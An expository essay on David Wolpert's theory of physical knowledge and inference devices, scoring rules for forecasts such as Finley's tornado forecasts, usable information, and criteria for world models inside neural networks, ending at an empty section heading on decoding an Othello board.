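Wolpert offers physical knowledge as an alternative to the usual treatment of knowledge in epistemic logic. In the version that the economist Robert Aumann pioneered, a claim corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true. A function $K$ assigns to each world $u$ the set $K(u)$ of worlds that the agent considers possible there, and $K(u)$ always contains $u$. The agent knows a claim in $u$ if the claim is true in every world in $K(u)$.

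The formalism doesn't restrict what can be an agent. If a rock on the moon is hot only in sunlight, let $K(u)$ be the worlds in which it has the same temperature as in $u$. If the rock is hot in $u$, then it is hot, and therefore in sunlight, in every world in $K(u)$, so it "knows" that it is in sunlight. Wolpert attributes this result to the formalism leaving out questions. He argues that anyone who knows something can answer questions about it, which a rock can't do.

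Epistemic logic of this kind also makes every agent logically omniscient, meaning it knows everything that follows from what it knows. If a claim $A$ is true throughout $K(u)$ and $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is also true throughout $K(u)$. Under this logic, someone who learns the product of two huge primes instantly knows both primes, even without a computer. Logicians have tried to fix this by limiting the agent's computing power or by allowing impossible worlds, but Wolpert finds none of these fixes broadly convincing.

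Physical knowledge doesn't have this consequence. Suppose a thermometer correctly answers "is it ten degrees?", and worlds at ten, five and minus five degrees all occur under the setup for that question. It answers yes at ten and no at the other two. Over the worlds where it is ten degrees, the thermometer can know that it is. But its answers under this setup don't correctly report whether the temperature is above freezing, because it answers no at both five and minus five. If no other setup gives a correct report, the thermometer doesn't know that it is above freezing, even though ten degrees is. A person reading the display could infer that it is above freezing, but Wolpert counts that as the person's reasoning, separate from physical knowledge.

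This avoids omniscience rather bluntly. The thermometer fails to know that ten degrees is above freezing because no setup reliably answers that question, which is also why someone fails to know the prime factors of a number. It makes no difference how easy the missing step is. A device can even know that two claims are both true without knowing one of them, and Wolpert accepts that his definition departs from the ordinary meaning of "knowledge". The bluntness is useful for testing a device, because success on one variable doesn't count towards any other, however closely the two are connected.

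Wolpert says that physical knowledge also excludes the rock, but the definition alone doesn't do so. Suppose a meteorite may have left the rock lying with its flat side up or down, independently of the sun, and define a device like this:

| World | Flat side $X$ | Rock's temperature | Conclusion $Y$ | Rock is in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | up | hot | 1 | sunlight |
| b | up | cold | −1 | shade |
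| c | down | hot | −1 | sunlight |
| d | down | cold | 1 | shade |

Let "up" pose the question "is the rock in sunlight?" and "down" the question "is it in shade?". The conclusion is then correct in every world, and the answer to each question is yes in some worlds and no in others. The rock is an infallible self-aware device, and it knows that it is in sunlight over a and c and that it is in shade over b and d. It meets every condition in this section that applies to a single variable, including the single $\xi$.

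A good objection to this device is that nothing treats the flat side as a question, or the combination of side and temperature as an answer. But this objection concerns the interpretation of $X$, $Y$ and $Q$, which the mathematics takes as given. Wolpert's thermometer has the same form as the rock, but people made it to be set and read.

An interpretation can also contain most of the computation credited to the system. A barograph draws the air pressure on a roll of paper. If $Y$ is defined as the answer that a first-rate forecasting program would give when run on the roll, the paper counts as knowing tomorrow's weather as well as the program does. The roll contains the data, but the forecasting is all in the definition of $Y$. A limit on how much computation $Y$ may involve would rule out the barograph but not the rock, whose conclusion takes only a comparison of two facts.

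Anyone who credits a system with knowledge therefore needs a reason for treating one thing as the question and another as the answer, beyond the fact that doing so makes the answers correct. When someone types a question and the system replies on the screen, ordinary use provides that reason. For states deep inside a system, evidence that another part of the system uses them as answers would provide it.

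### Systems that act without answering

The demand for answers may also exclude too much. A simple thermostat closes a relay, which turns on the heating, exactly when the room is cold. If the relay is the conclusion, with closed meaning yes, and the variable is the room's temperature just before the heating responds, then the relay correctly answers "is it cold?". But weak inference requires the device to answer "is it warm?" as well, and no setting makes the relay close exactly when the room is warm. So this thermostat neither weakly infers nor physically knows whether the room is cold or warm.

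Suppose the thermostat also has a switch for cooling. With the switch at "cool", the relay closes and turns on the air conditioning exactly when the room is warm. The two positions of the switch serve as the two questions, and the thermostat now passes every test that the rock passed, although its sensor is no better than before.

A person watching the first thermostat could also supply what it lacks by reading an open relay as a yes to "is it warm?". Wolpert usually counts the user as part of the device, and thermostat and user together would pass. He has a reason to insist on questions and answers, since without them only the correlation between relay and room is left. Measures of correlation such as mutual information give a device that is always wrong the same score as one that is always right. But counting the user makes the verdict on the thermostat depend on whether somebody is standing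 next to it, which is strange for a claim about its grasp of the temperature.

The thermostat with the cooling switch suggests a way to apply the standard to systems that never answer anything. Unlike the simple thermostat, it uses the same temperature reading for two purposes, warming a cold room and cooling a warm one. If an animal or a machine can be given different goals, we can treat its goal as the question and its choice of action as the conclusion. A rat that goes to the left arm of a maze for food when hungry and to the right arm for water when thirsty gives evidence about where it takes each to be, provided that it still chooses correctly after someone swaps the food and water. A system with only one fixed response can't pass this kind of test because its behaviour gives no way to ask for the information in two forms, so failing doesn't show that it lacks the information.

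## Inference when possible worlds have probabilities

Weak inference, strong inference and physical knowledge all require guarantees, so even a rare mistake can rule them out. If every setup of a thermometer has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a wrong answer, the thermometer does not infer the temperature. Real instruments always have some such risk, so Wolpert adds a probability distribution $P$ over the possible worlds and replaces the guarantee with a score.

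### Covariance accuracy

For a variable $\Gamma$ with a finite number $n$ of values, the covariance accuracy of a device $\mathcal{D} = (X, Y)$ is

$$\mathrm{cov}(\mathcal{D}, \Gamma) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\gamma \in \Gamma(U)} \max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[\, Y\, \delta_\gamma(\Gamma) \mid X = x \,\big]$$

The product $Y\,\delta_\gamma(\Gamma)$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so its expected value under a given setup is the chance of a right answer minus the chance of a wrong one. A device that is right 95% of the time gets 0.9, a coin toss gets 0, and a device that is always wrong gets −1. For each probe, the formula takes the highest expected value over all setups, then averages these maximums over the $n$ probes.

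The Greenwich predictor no longer weakly infers the sky when the fifth world is added to its four, because in that world it wrongly answers "yes" to "cloudy?". If the fifth world has a probability of 1% and the other four are equally likely, the setup "cloudy?" still has an expected agreement of 0.96 with the truth about cloud, and the setup "clear?" has one of 1 with the truth about clear sky. The covariance accuracy is the average of the two, 0.98.

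If every world has positive probability, a device scores 1 exactly when it weakly infers the variable. The score is an average of terms that cannot exceed 1, so it is 1 only if every term is 1. A term is 1 only if some setup gives the right answer with probability 1. Since no world has probability zero, the answer must then be right in every world with that setup, which is the condition for weak inference. Conversely, a setup that always gives the right answer makes the term 1. If the fifth world had probability zero, the predictor would score 1 without weakly inferring the sky.

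The score also has the faults of weak inference. The lamp that lights in a single world weakly infers every variable with three or more values, so it scores 1 on all of them. It does so even if that world has a probability of one in a billion, because the score depends only on what happens given a setup, not on how likely the setup is.

Every device scores 0 on its own conclusion. Whatever the setup, it is always right about whether its answer is yes, which contributes 1, and always wrong about whether its answer is no, which contributes −1. A coin toss independent of the weather also scores 0 on rain, but because it is right half the time on each question.

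### The theorems under uncertainty

Without probabilities, if one device strongly infers a second, and the second weakly infers a variable, then the first also weakly infers that variable. For each question about the variable, some setup of the first device puts the second in a setup where its answer must be right, and guarantees that the first gives the same answer. Wolpert shows that this rule can fail completely when the second device is only nearly perfect. His example has ten worlds. In the version below, a forecaster answers questions about rain and a mimic answers questions about the forecaster. In each pair of worlds, the forecaster says yes in one and no in the other.

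| Worlds | Forecaster's setup | Mimic's setup | Mimic's answer | Weather | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | "rain?" | 1 | same as forecaster's | rain | $(1-p)/4$ |
| C, D | "rain?" | 2 | opposite | rain | $(1-p)/4$ |
| E, F | "dry?" | 3 | same as forecaster's | dry | $(1-p)/4$ |
| G, H | "dry?" | 4 | opposite | dry | $(1-p)/4$ |
| I | "rain?" | 5 | yes, as forecaster's | rain | $p/2$ |
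| J | "dry?" | 5 | no, as forecaster's | rain | $p/2$ |

The forecaster is right in I and J and guesses in the other eight worlds, so her covariance accuracy is $p$, which can be as close to 1 as we like. Setups 1 to 4 fix which question she is answering and guarantee a correct answer about what she says, so the mimic strongly infers her, but it scores 0 on the weather.

Setups 1 to 4 occur only in the eight worlds where the forecaster guesses, and the mimic reproduces her perfectly there, including her guesses. Setup 5 covers the worlds where she is right. The mimic gives the same answer as she does there too, but the setup doesn't fix her question. It rains in both I and J, and the mimic says yes in one and no in the other. This could not have happened if the forecaster had been infallible, because she would have been right in any worlds that the mimic's setups picked out. Since she is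 right with probability 0.99, all her mistakes can be in those worlds.

The theorem that two devices with independent setups can't infer each other also weakens. In Wolpert's second example, each device has a dial with positions 1 and −1. When both dials are at 1, the devices' answers always agree, and in the other three combinations they always differ. Each device uses position 1 to ask whether the other's answer is yes, and position −1 to ask whether it is no. With its dial at −1, a device is always right. With its dial at 1, it is wrong only if the other dial is at −1. If the combination of two 1s has probability $2a$ and each of the others has probability $2b$, both devices score

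$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a-b}{a+b} + 1\right) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With $b = 0.01$, $a$ is 0.47 and each device scores about 0.98. All four combinations of dials are possible, so the devices count as distinguishable, and the original theorem still rules out perfect mutual inference. But the combinations in which they conflict have a total probability of only 4%.

Wolpert recovers a substantial limit by replacing distinguishability with statistical independence, which means that the position of one dial gives no information about the other's. He shows that if the dials are independent and each position has probability 1/2, the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4.

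The proof is short. For a variable with two values, the probes are opposites, so a device with two setups scores half the difference between its expected agreement under one setup and under the other. Let $z_1, z_2, z_3, z_4$ be the probabilities that the answers agree when the dials are at (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1). Then the accuracies are

$$\epsilon_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|(z_1 - z_4) + (z_2 - z_3)\big|, \qquad \epsilon_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|(z_1 - z_4) - (z_2 - z_3)\big|$$

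The two scores add up to the larger of $|z_1 - z_4|$ and $|z_2 - z_3|$, which cannot exceed 1, so their product is at most 1/4. The limit on the sum is more informative than the limit on the product, which Wolpert reports. If one device scores a perfect 1, the other must score 0, as with the purple and yellow particles on the grid. If the scores are equal and add up to 1, each device scores 1/2 by always being right on one question about the other and guessing on the second.

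The limit depends on the even distribution as well as on independence. If the answers still agree only when both dials are at 1, but the dials are independent and each is at −1 only 1% of the time, both devices score 0.99. Wolpert's general formula allows this because it includes the probabilities of the dial positions. Even independent devices can therefore come arbitrarily close to mutual inference if their dials are rarely at −1.

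Wolpert compares the bound to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which sets a minimum for the product of the uncertainties in a particle's position and momentum. He says the likeness is only formal. His theory has no measure of distance or time, so it can't yet express or derive Heisenberg's principle.

### A setup that always says no

Suppose a roulette wheel has 1,000 numbers and a device answers "no" to every question about where the ball will land. In any world, the ball lands on one number, so "no" is the right answer to 999 of the 1,000 probes. The device's score is at least 0.998.

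This follows from Wolpert's proof of a lower bound on covariance accuracy. In every world, exactly one probe of $\Gamma$ equals 1 and the other $n - 1$ equal −1, so the probes add up to $2 - n$. The maximum for each probe is at least as large as the value under any one setup $x$ that we care to fix. Adding over the probes gives

$$\mathrm{cov}(\mathcal{D}, \Gamma) \;\geq\; \frac{2 - n}{n}\; \mathbb{E}_P[\,Y \mid X = x\,] \qquad \text{for every } x$$

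If the device always says no under some setup, the expectation for that setup is −1 and the bound is $1 - 2/n$. This is 1/3 for three values, 0.8 for ten and 0.998 for a thousand. The bound doesn't depend on how likely the different values are.

Wolpert states his bound using the setup with the largest expected $Y$, and calls that quantity the device's "inference power", its ability to say yes. The inequality is correct, but when $n$ is greater than 2 the factor $2 - n$ is negative, so the strongest bound comes from the setup with the smallest expected $Y$. The ability to say no is therefore what guarantees a high score. His example of a device that exactly meets the bound contains the same error, because taking a negative factor outside a maximum turns the maximum into a minimum. With the sign corrected, the example counts against the score. The variable's values are equally likely whatever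 the device's setup and answer, so the answers contain no information about the variable, yet a device of this kind with an always-no setup scores exactly $1 - 2/n$.

Wolpert suggests an alternative score that takes the worst probe instead of the average, which fits the malicious demon who chooses the question. This doesn't help with the roulette wheel, because if the numbers are equally likely, "no" has a 99.9% chance of being right about each, and the worst probe also scores 0.998. It does help when one value is common. If the chance of rain is 50% under a setup that always says no, the setup's expected agreement on "will it rain?" is 0, and the device needs a better setup for that question.

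Meteorologists met this problem long ago. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells how Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes in 1884:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley was right in 96.6% of the 2,803 cases, but G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting no tornado would have been right in 98.2%. Covariance accuracy also ranks Finley lower. If the setup contains only the question, and each forecaster gives opposite answers to "tornado?" and "no tornado?", Finley scores 0.932 and someone who never forecasts a tornado scores 0.964. Yet Finley correctly forecast slightly more than half of the tornadoes, according to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research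 centre.

Gilbert's remedy was to subtract the number of tornadoes that Finley could have expected to forecast correctly by chance. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a simpler one the same year. He took the fraction of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the fraction of quiet periods for which he had wrongly forecast a tornado:

$$\frac{28}{51} - \frac{72}{2752} \approx 0.523$$

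A forecaster who always says yes, or always says no, scores 0 on Peirce's measure. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who is always wrong scores −1.

Statistical covariance would also give the constant answer a score of 0. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is 0 whenever one of them never varies. Despite its name, covariance accuracy doesn't subtract the product of the averages. Peirce's measure is the covariance between forecast and event, divided by the variance of the event.

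We can combine Peirce's measure with the question function $Q$ to get a score for each probe:

$$P\big(Y = 1 \mid Q = \delta_\gamma(\Gamma),\, \Gamma = \gamma\big) \;-\; P\big(Y = 1 \mid Q = \delta_\gamma(\Gamma),\, \Gamma \neq \gamma\big)$$

This is how often the device says yes when asked whether the variable has a certain value and it does, minus how often it says yes when it doesn't. Neither Peirce nor Wolpert proposed the combination, but it deals with several earlier cases. The Greenwich predictor with the crossed wire gets −1. The program that always forecasts cloud gets 0, because the pressure now varies according to $P$ and nobody can choose the mornings that suit the program. The predictor with a "draft" switch, which is infallible only when the switch is off, loses points in proportion to how often the switch is on and how inaccurate its answers are then. The rock on the moon still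 gets 1, because the problem there was how we interpreted its states.

### The device that is always wrong

Mutual information, the usual measure of how much one variable reveals about another, is the average reduction in uncertainty about one from learning the other. Wolpert rejects it as a way to score a device because it gives the highest possible score to a device that, under the setup in question, always answers a probe wrongly. Such a device has no chance of being right, but its answer completely determines the truth. In his theory, the conclusion 1 means "yes", whereas mutual information doesn't depend on what the symbols mean.

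| Behaviour under one setup, for one of 1,000 equally likely values | Expected agreement | Mutual information | Peirce's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | maximum | 1 |
| Always wrong | −1 | maximum | −1 |
| Always says no | 0.998 | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information gives a sensible result for the device that always says no, where covariance accuracy fails. Wolpert uses mutual information for a different purpose, to measure how nearly independent two devices' setups are, because a correlation between setups can't be right or wrong.

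His own score doesn't always penalize wrong answers either. Each of the crossed-wire predictor's answers is right for the question that the operator didn't ask, so with two kinds of sky it has a covariance accuracy of 1. The score falls quickly with more values. If a crossed wire reverses every answer about $n$ equally likely values, the best setup for a probe is one meant for some other value, and the score is $4/n - 1$, which is 1/3 for three values, 0 for four and −0.996 for a thousand.

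A defender of mutual information can correctly reply that anyone who knows about the wire can easily reverse the answers. But mutual information is defined using the best possible predictor, which can also carry out any other translation, however difficult. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) describes mutual information as the amount by which this predictor's expected log loss falls when it receives the extra information. Log loss is a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what actually happened.

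Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to someone who can't break the code. Their alternative restricts the user to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors. If $A$ is the device's answer and $B$ is the true one, the usable information is

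$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(A \to B) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](B)\big] \;-\; \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[A](B)\big]$$

The first term is the lowest expected log loss the user can achieve without hearing the answer, and the second is the lowest she can achieve after hearing it. Suppose she can ignore the device or believe it to some degree, but can't treat its "yes" as evidence for "no". If the device is always wrong, she does best to ignore it, and the usable information is zero. If we add predictors that reverse the device's answers to the family, the usable information rises to the full mutual information. Choosing the family therefore specifies which relabellings the user can perform, which the defender's reply left vague.

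The same definition helps with the barograph, whose roll of paper seemed to contain knowledge of tomorrow's weather once a forecasting program interpreted it. For a user who can only read off the pressure, the roll may contain little usable information about tomorrow. Running the program can increase that amount, whereas processing data can never increase ordinary mutual information.

The relabelling also has to be fixed before the test. Wolpert considers a definition of inference in which a device may answer in any code, as long as some translation makes its answers correct. He finds it unsatisfying because nothing settles in advance what an answer means. A user who knows that the wire is always crossed can reverse every answer. But if the wire is crossed only on some days, and she decides which days those were after seeing the weather, the accuracy comes from her observation of the weather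 rather than from the device.

Wolpert later returned to mutual information with Artemy Kolchinsky and tried to separate out its meaningful part. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) considers how scrambling the correlations between a system and its environment affects the system's viability, roughly its capacity to go on existing. The semantic information is the smallest amount of correlation that preserves full viability, and the rest consists of "meaningless bits". On this account, meaning depends on how the information contributes to the system's viability, so nobody needs to read one state as "yes", and a crossed wire does no harm if the rest of the system is built to match it. This suits organisms better than instruments, since a telescope's readings needn't help it survive.

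### Guessing an event and stating its probability

Suppose the chance of cloud is 70% every day and no available evidence improves on that. The best yes/no device always answers yes to "cloudy?" and no to "clear?", which gives it a covariance accuracy of 0.4. A device that puts the chance of cloud at 51% would give the same answers as one that puts it at 99%. A device that answered "cloudy" at random on 70% of days would match the real frequency, but it would be right only 58% of the time and score 0.16. Covariance accuracy measures how well a device guesses what will happen, so a device can score well while having the probabilities badly wrong.

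Wolpert mentions that one could extend the theory so that a device infers the probability of an event by answering whether that probability has a specified value. But his variables must take at least two values, and under a single fixed $P$ the probability of cloud is the same in every world. The natural variable to use instead is the probability of cloud given some evidence, such as the dawn pressure, because that varies from world to world.

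The more common approach is to have the device state a probability and score it directly. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each combination of stated probability and outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if stating anything else gives a higher expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 introduced the squared difference $(p - y)^2$ between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For a forecaster who believes that the probability is $q$, the expected penalty is $(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$, which is lowest when $p = q$. If the penalty were the plain difference $|p - y|$, someone who believed in a 70% chance would do best to announce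 100%. Log loss is also strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel include a theorem that, under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who uses evidence gets the lowest expected penalty only by stating the correct probabilities given that evidence, except perhaps for evidence that has probability zero.

Even a proper score needs to be compared with a baseline. If we treat Finley's forecasts as probabilities of 100% and 0%, his average Brier penalty is 0.034, while someone who always says 0% gets 0.018. But when Finley forecast a tornado, one occurred 28% of the time, and when he didn't, one occurred 0.85% of the time. If we replace his two forecasts with those percentages, his penalty falls to 0.0153, which is 14% lower than the 0.0179 for always stating the overall frequency of 1.8%. This test favours Finley because the percentages come from the same cases used for scoring, but it does show that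 his forecasts carried information that can't be seen from the count of right answers.

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle arrived at the same 14% in 1884 using a different measure. Murphy reports the value as 0.142 and notes that the measure also gives the top score of 1 to a forecaster who is wrong every time. The measure is the square of the correlation between forecast and event, so, like mutual information, it does not depend on the direction of the correlation.

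The same forecast is best under every strictly proper scoring rule, but Waghmare and Ziegel warn that these rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. A forecaster who always gives tornadoes a probability of 0% incurs only a small penalty under the Brier score, but an infinite log loss once a tornado occurs. The appropriate score depends on how bad it is to be certain and wrong.

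### Whose probabilities

All these scores depend on $P$, and Wolpert holds that a probability distribution reflects the uncertainty of a particular agent, such as a scientist making a prediction. Two scientists can therefore give different scores to the same device without disagreeing about how it works. A scientist who gives the fifth Greenwich world a probability of 1% scores the predictor at 0.98, and one who gives that world 20% scores the predictor at 0.67.

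The device's own probabilities are a poor standard for judging it. A person who forecasts the weather by tossing a coin, and is certain the coin is always right, would get a perfect score under his own distribution. His certainty is the probabilistic version of removing from $U$ every world in which the coin was wrong.

Frequencies from a test are harder to rig, but they describe only the conditions of the test. Finley's came from 18 districts of the central and eastern United States between March and May. If his success rates for tornadoes and for quiet periods had stayed the same in a place where half of all periods brought a tornado, he would have been right 76% of the time, and the person who always said no, 50%. Their order would have reversed without either of them doing anything differently. Peirce's measure would have stayed at 0.523, since it treats tornadoes and quiet periods separately.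 But it too would change if the tornadoes in the new place were harder for Finley to recognize, and no score computed from the original 2,803 forecasts could show that.

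## Whether a model needs internal structure as well as correct answers

Knowing how Finley arrived at his forecasts would make it easier to tell how well he would do somewhere else. Wolpert's definitions depend only on a device's setups and answers, not on how it produces the answers, so a device that looks up every answer in a table can satisfy them as easily as one that works the answers out.

The Greenwich predictor could be such a table, with a row for each combination of dawn pressure and question. If every entry is right, the table is infallible and strongly infers the mapping from pressure to sky. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a similar example from tic-tac-toe. A program could predict the next position perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves so far. There are 549,946 possible sequences, counting unfinished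 games and the empty sequence, so the table would fit on a phone. Yet Li and colleagues find it unhelpful to say that this program has a "model" of the game.

### The argument for matching parts

An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will survive a gale can put a small copy of it in a wind tunnel and apply what she learns to the real one. The philosopher Chris Swoyer, writing in 1991, called this surrogative reasoning. He explained its success by a shared structure: the relations among the parts of the representation mirror the relations among the parts of the thing it represents. Applied to the lookup table, the argument has four premises:

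1. People can use a model to work out facts about its target that they have not already recorded.
2. This works reliably only if each step in the model leads to the state that stands for the result of the same step in the target.
3. The model must therefore have states that stand for the target's states and that change in the same pattern.
4. A lookup table contains only recorded answers, so nothing in it changes in the same pattern as the game.

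If all four are true, the table is not a model of tic-tac-toe, however good its answers are.

The third premise describes a homomorphism, which is a map from one system's states to another's that preserves how the states change. A British traffic light shows what this requires. It goes from red to red and amber together, then to green, then to amber, then back to red. Here are two ways of reducing its four states to two:

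| Light now | Light next | Steady or changing? | Stop or go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red and amber | steady, then changing | stop, then stop |
| red and amber | green | changing, then steady | stop, then go |
| green | amber | steady, then changing | go, then stop |
| amber | red | changing, then steady | stop, then stop |

"Steady" always leads to "changing" and "changing" to "steady". A two-state system that alternates therefore gets the same result whether we simplify the light first and then take a step, or take the step first and then simplify:

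$$\phi(\text{next}(s)) = \text{next}'(\phi(s)) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

Here $\phi$ is the simplifying map and $\text{next}'$ is the rule of the simpler system. "Stop or go" is not a homomorphism, because "stop" sometimes leads to "stop" and sometimes to "go", while $\text{next}'$ must give each state a single successor.

A homomorphism can be uninformative, because every system maps onto one that has a single state and never changes. It can also hold between unrelated things. The seasons form a cycle of four, as the traffic light's states do, so the two match exactly, but nobody would call the seasons a model of the traffic light.

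### The argument for correct inferences alone

Mauricio Suárez, another philosopher of science, made several objections of this kind to structural accounts, and in 2004 he proposed one that doesn't require shared structure. On his inferential account, A represents B only if people use A to stand for B and A allows a competent and informed person to draw specific inferences about B. The tic-tac-toe table meets both conditions for anyone who uses it to follow a game.

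One of his arguments against structure as the essence of representation is that representation has a direction. If two systems match exactly, each matches the other, but a street map represents a city without the city representing the map. Another is that a representation can contain errors. An old map of a country that puts a lake in the wrong place still represents that country, although their structures differ.

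A structuralist can answer both points by requiring that somebody use the match and by allowing it to be approximate. The claim that reliable inference always needs a match (premise 2) is harder to defend. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, though nothing in the instrument moves like a weather front. Suárez can also accept Swoyer's explanation of why scale models and maps work, because he treats shared structure as a common means of representing rather than as what makes something a representation.

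When a table covers every question anyone will ask, the disagreement is largely about the word "model". It has practical consequences when questions go beyond the table. If someone deletes a row, the program that uses the table has no answer for that sequence of moves, whereas a program that applies the rules to a stored board works as before.

The inferential account also relies on a user, which suits maps better than neural networks. People intend a map to be about a city, but nobody intends a pattern of activity inside a network to be about anything. As with the rock on the moon, the reason for interpreting the pattern one way has to come from somewhere else, such as how the rest of the network uses it.

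### How far a perfect predictor can be simplified

Each new move takes the program from one row of the table to another, and each row corresponds to exactly one position on the board. Mapping rows to positions is therefore a homomorphism from the table to the game, which weakens the premise that nothing in the table changes the way the game does.

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, seek to simplify the simulated environments in which people test AI agents without changing anything an agent could detect. An agent learns about its environment only through its own actions and the outcomes that follow, so it cannot distinguish two environments that give the same probabilities of outcomes for every sequence of actions. They count a process as a world model of such an environment if its current state, together with the current action, contains everything from the past that bears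 on the next outcome, and if later actions cannot affect earlier states. A complete record of past actions and outcomes always qualifies, and they compare it to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget anything.

Such a record can usually be much smaller. Two states can merge if, after every action, they give the same probabilities for the next outcome and for the next merged state. Computer scientists call this bisimulation, and Rosas and colleagues prove that merging states this way amounts to applying a homomorphism that leaves all the outcomes unchanged. Which states can merge depends on which outcomes matter. If we only want to predict whether the traffic light is steady or changing, red can merge with green, and the other two states can merge with each other. If we want to predict stop or go, no states can merge, because the three "stop" states are different numbers of steps away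 from green.

Starting from the complete record, we can merge any two histories $h$ and $h'$ that give the same predictions about everything that could follow:

$$P(\text{outcomes} \mid h, \text{actions}) = P(\text{outcomes} \mid h', \text{actions}) \quad \text{for all future sequences}$$

The result is called the ε-transducer. It is the smallest world model whose state contains only information from the past, and every other such model can be reduced to it by merging states. Suppose the outcomes to predict in tic-tac-toe are which squares are free and whether the game is over. All histories that lead to the same position merge, so the 549,946 rows shrink to at most 5,478 states, the number of positions that can occur. Finished games with the same free squares also merge, whoever won, because the winner doesn't affect any later outcome. So the smallest perfect predictor may omit facts that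 people would include in the state of the game.

It follows that any system that keeps a running state and predicts every outcome as well as the past allows has states that map homomorphically onto the ε-transducer. The lookup table has this structure too, so a structuralist who wants to exclude it must require something more, such as a limit on how complicated the map may be.

Making a model as small as possible can also destroy its correspondence with anything in the world. Suppose that the predictions from state D equal those from A plus those from B minus those from C. We can't merge D with any of the other states, because its predictions differ from each of theirs. We could still remove it by replacing every arrival in D with a weight of 1 on A, 1 on B and −1 on C. The outcome probabilities stay correct, but the model now contains a negative "probability" of being in a state. Rosas and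 colleagues show that allowing such weights makes further reductions possible when no more states can be merged. However, nobody can run the resulting model by drawing one state after another, and its contents are hard to interpret.

### Criteria for a world model inside a network

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set the kind of limit that a structuralist needs. In world $u$, let $\alpha(u)$ be the input that a network receives, such as a list of moves or a camera image. The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns this input into activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The second part, $f_2$, turns the activations into an output. The activations contain a world model of a variable $\Gamma$ if there is a simple function $g$ such that

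$$g(f_1(\alpha(u))) = \Gamma(u) \quad \text{for every } u$$

The function $g$ is a decoder that reads the value of the variable off the activations. (Researchers usually call it a probe, but it is unrelated to Wolpert's yes/no probes.) "Simple" often means linear, so that $g$ can only take weighted sums of the activations. The variable also has to be simple, for example something that people can describe. Without these limits, anyone could pick an arbitrary function of the activations and call its output the variable. In practice the equation only has to hold approximately.

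The definition covers representing the current state of the world. It does not require the network to predict the effects of actions, and simulation is left to later work. Further conditions supplement the basic definition because a network can meet it for uninteresting reasons.

A world model is "learned" if the variable decoded from the network's activations could not be read directly off the input by a comparably simple function. Otherwise the information was already accessible in the input, and we learn little about the network by finding it in the activations. For example, counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography, so being able to place cities on a map with a linear decoder of a language model's activations is not enough to show that the network learned the map.

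A world model is "emergent" if no comparably simple function could recover the variable from the network's output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative must compute sentiment somewhere, so finding sentiment just before the output is unsurprising. "Emergent" here does not refer to how suddenly an ability appears during training. Emergence is one of two conditions meant to ensure that a world model is "nontrivial", meaning that it is not simply a consequence of the data or the task.

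The "causal" condition concerns how a network's world model affects its output. A world model is causally complete if its value $g(z)$, computed from activations $z$, determines the whole output $f_2(z)$, so that $\varphi(g(z)) = f_2(z)$ for some function $\varphi$. This is rarely realistic, so the paper also defines a partial version in which the model determines some aspect of the output that varies. It gives the example of a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the writer's sentiment. When researchers fixed that neuron at one value, the network wrote positive text, and at another, negative text. The neuron controlled the sentiment but not which character came next. According to the paper, general-purpose systems will probably have only "local" world models, for which the equations hold in some subset of possible worlds.

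Tic-tac-toe is a poor test of these criteria. Its marks never move or change, so if the input lists which square was played at each turn, a linear function can compute the position from it. If the criteria use linear decoders, no network that receives the moves in this form can count as having a "learned" model of the position, even if it stores a board and applies the rules.

A harder case is a lookup table for Othello on a four-by-four board, where moves change the colours of discs already in place. The table has one row for each sequence of moves, and each row lists the legal next moves. Its activations can be represented by one number per row, which is 1 for the row in use and 0 for the rest. A linear decoder can recover the board perfectly from these activations, because it can assign each row its own board position. The board is not a linear function of either the moves or the legal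 next moves, so the table seems to have a world model that is both learned and emergent.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest a comparison for spaces of very different sizes that deals with this problem. They replace the first part of the network with a random function and check whether a decoder can do equally well. Assigning the move sequences to rows at random makes no difference to the table's decoder, so its success is not evidence of internal structure. The table's decoder also fails on sequences it was not fitted to, because the weights for one row contain no information about any other. We can therefore distinguish a network from a table by testing whether a simple decoder fitted to some cases also works on cases left out of the fitting.

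### Decoding and editing an Othello board

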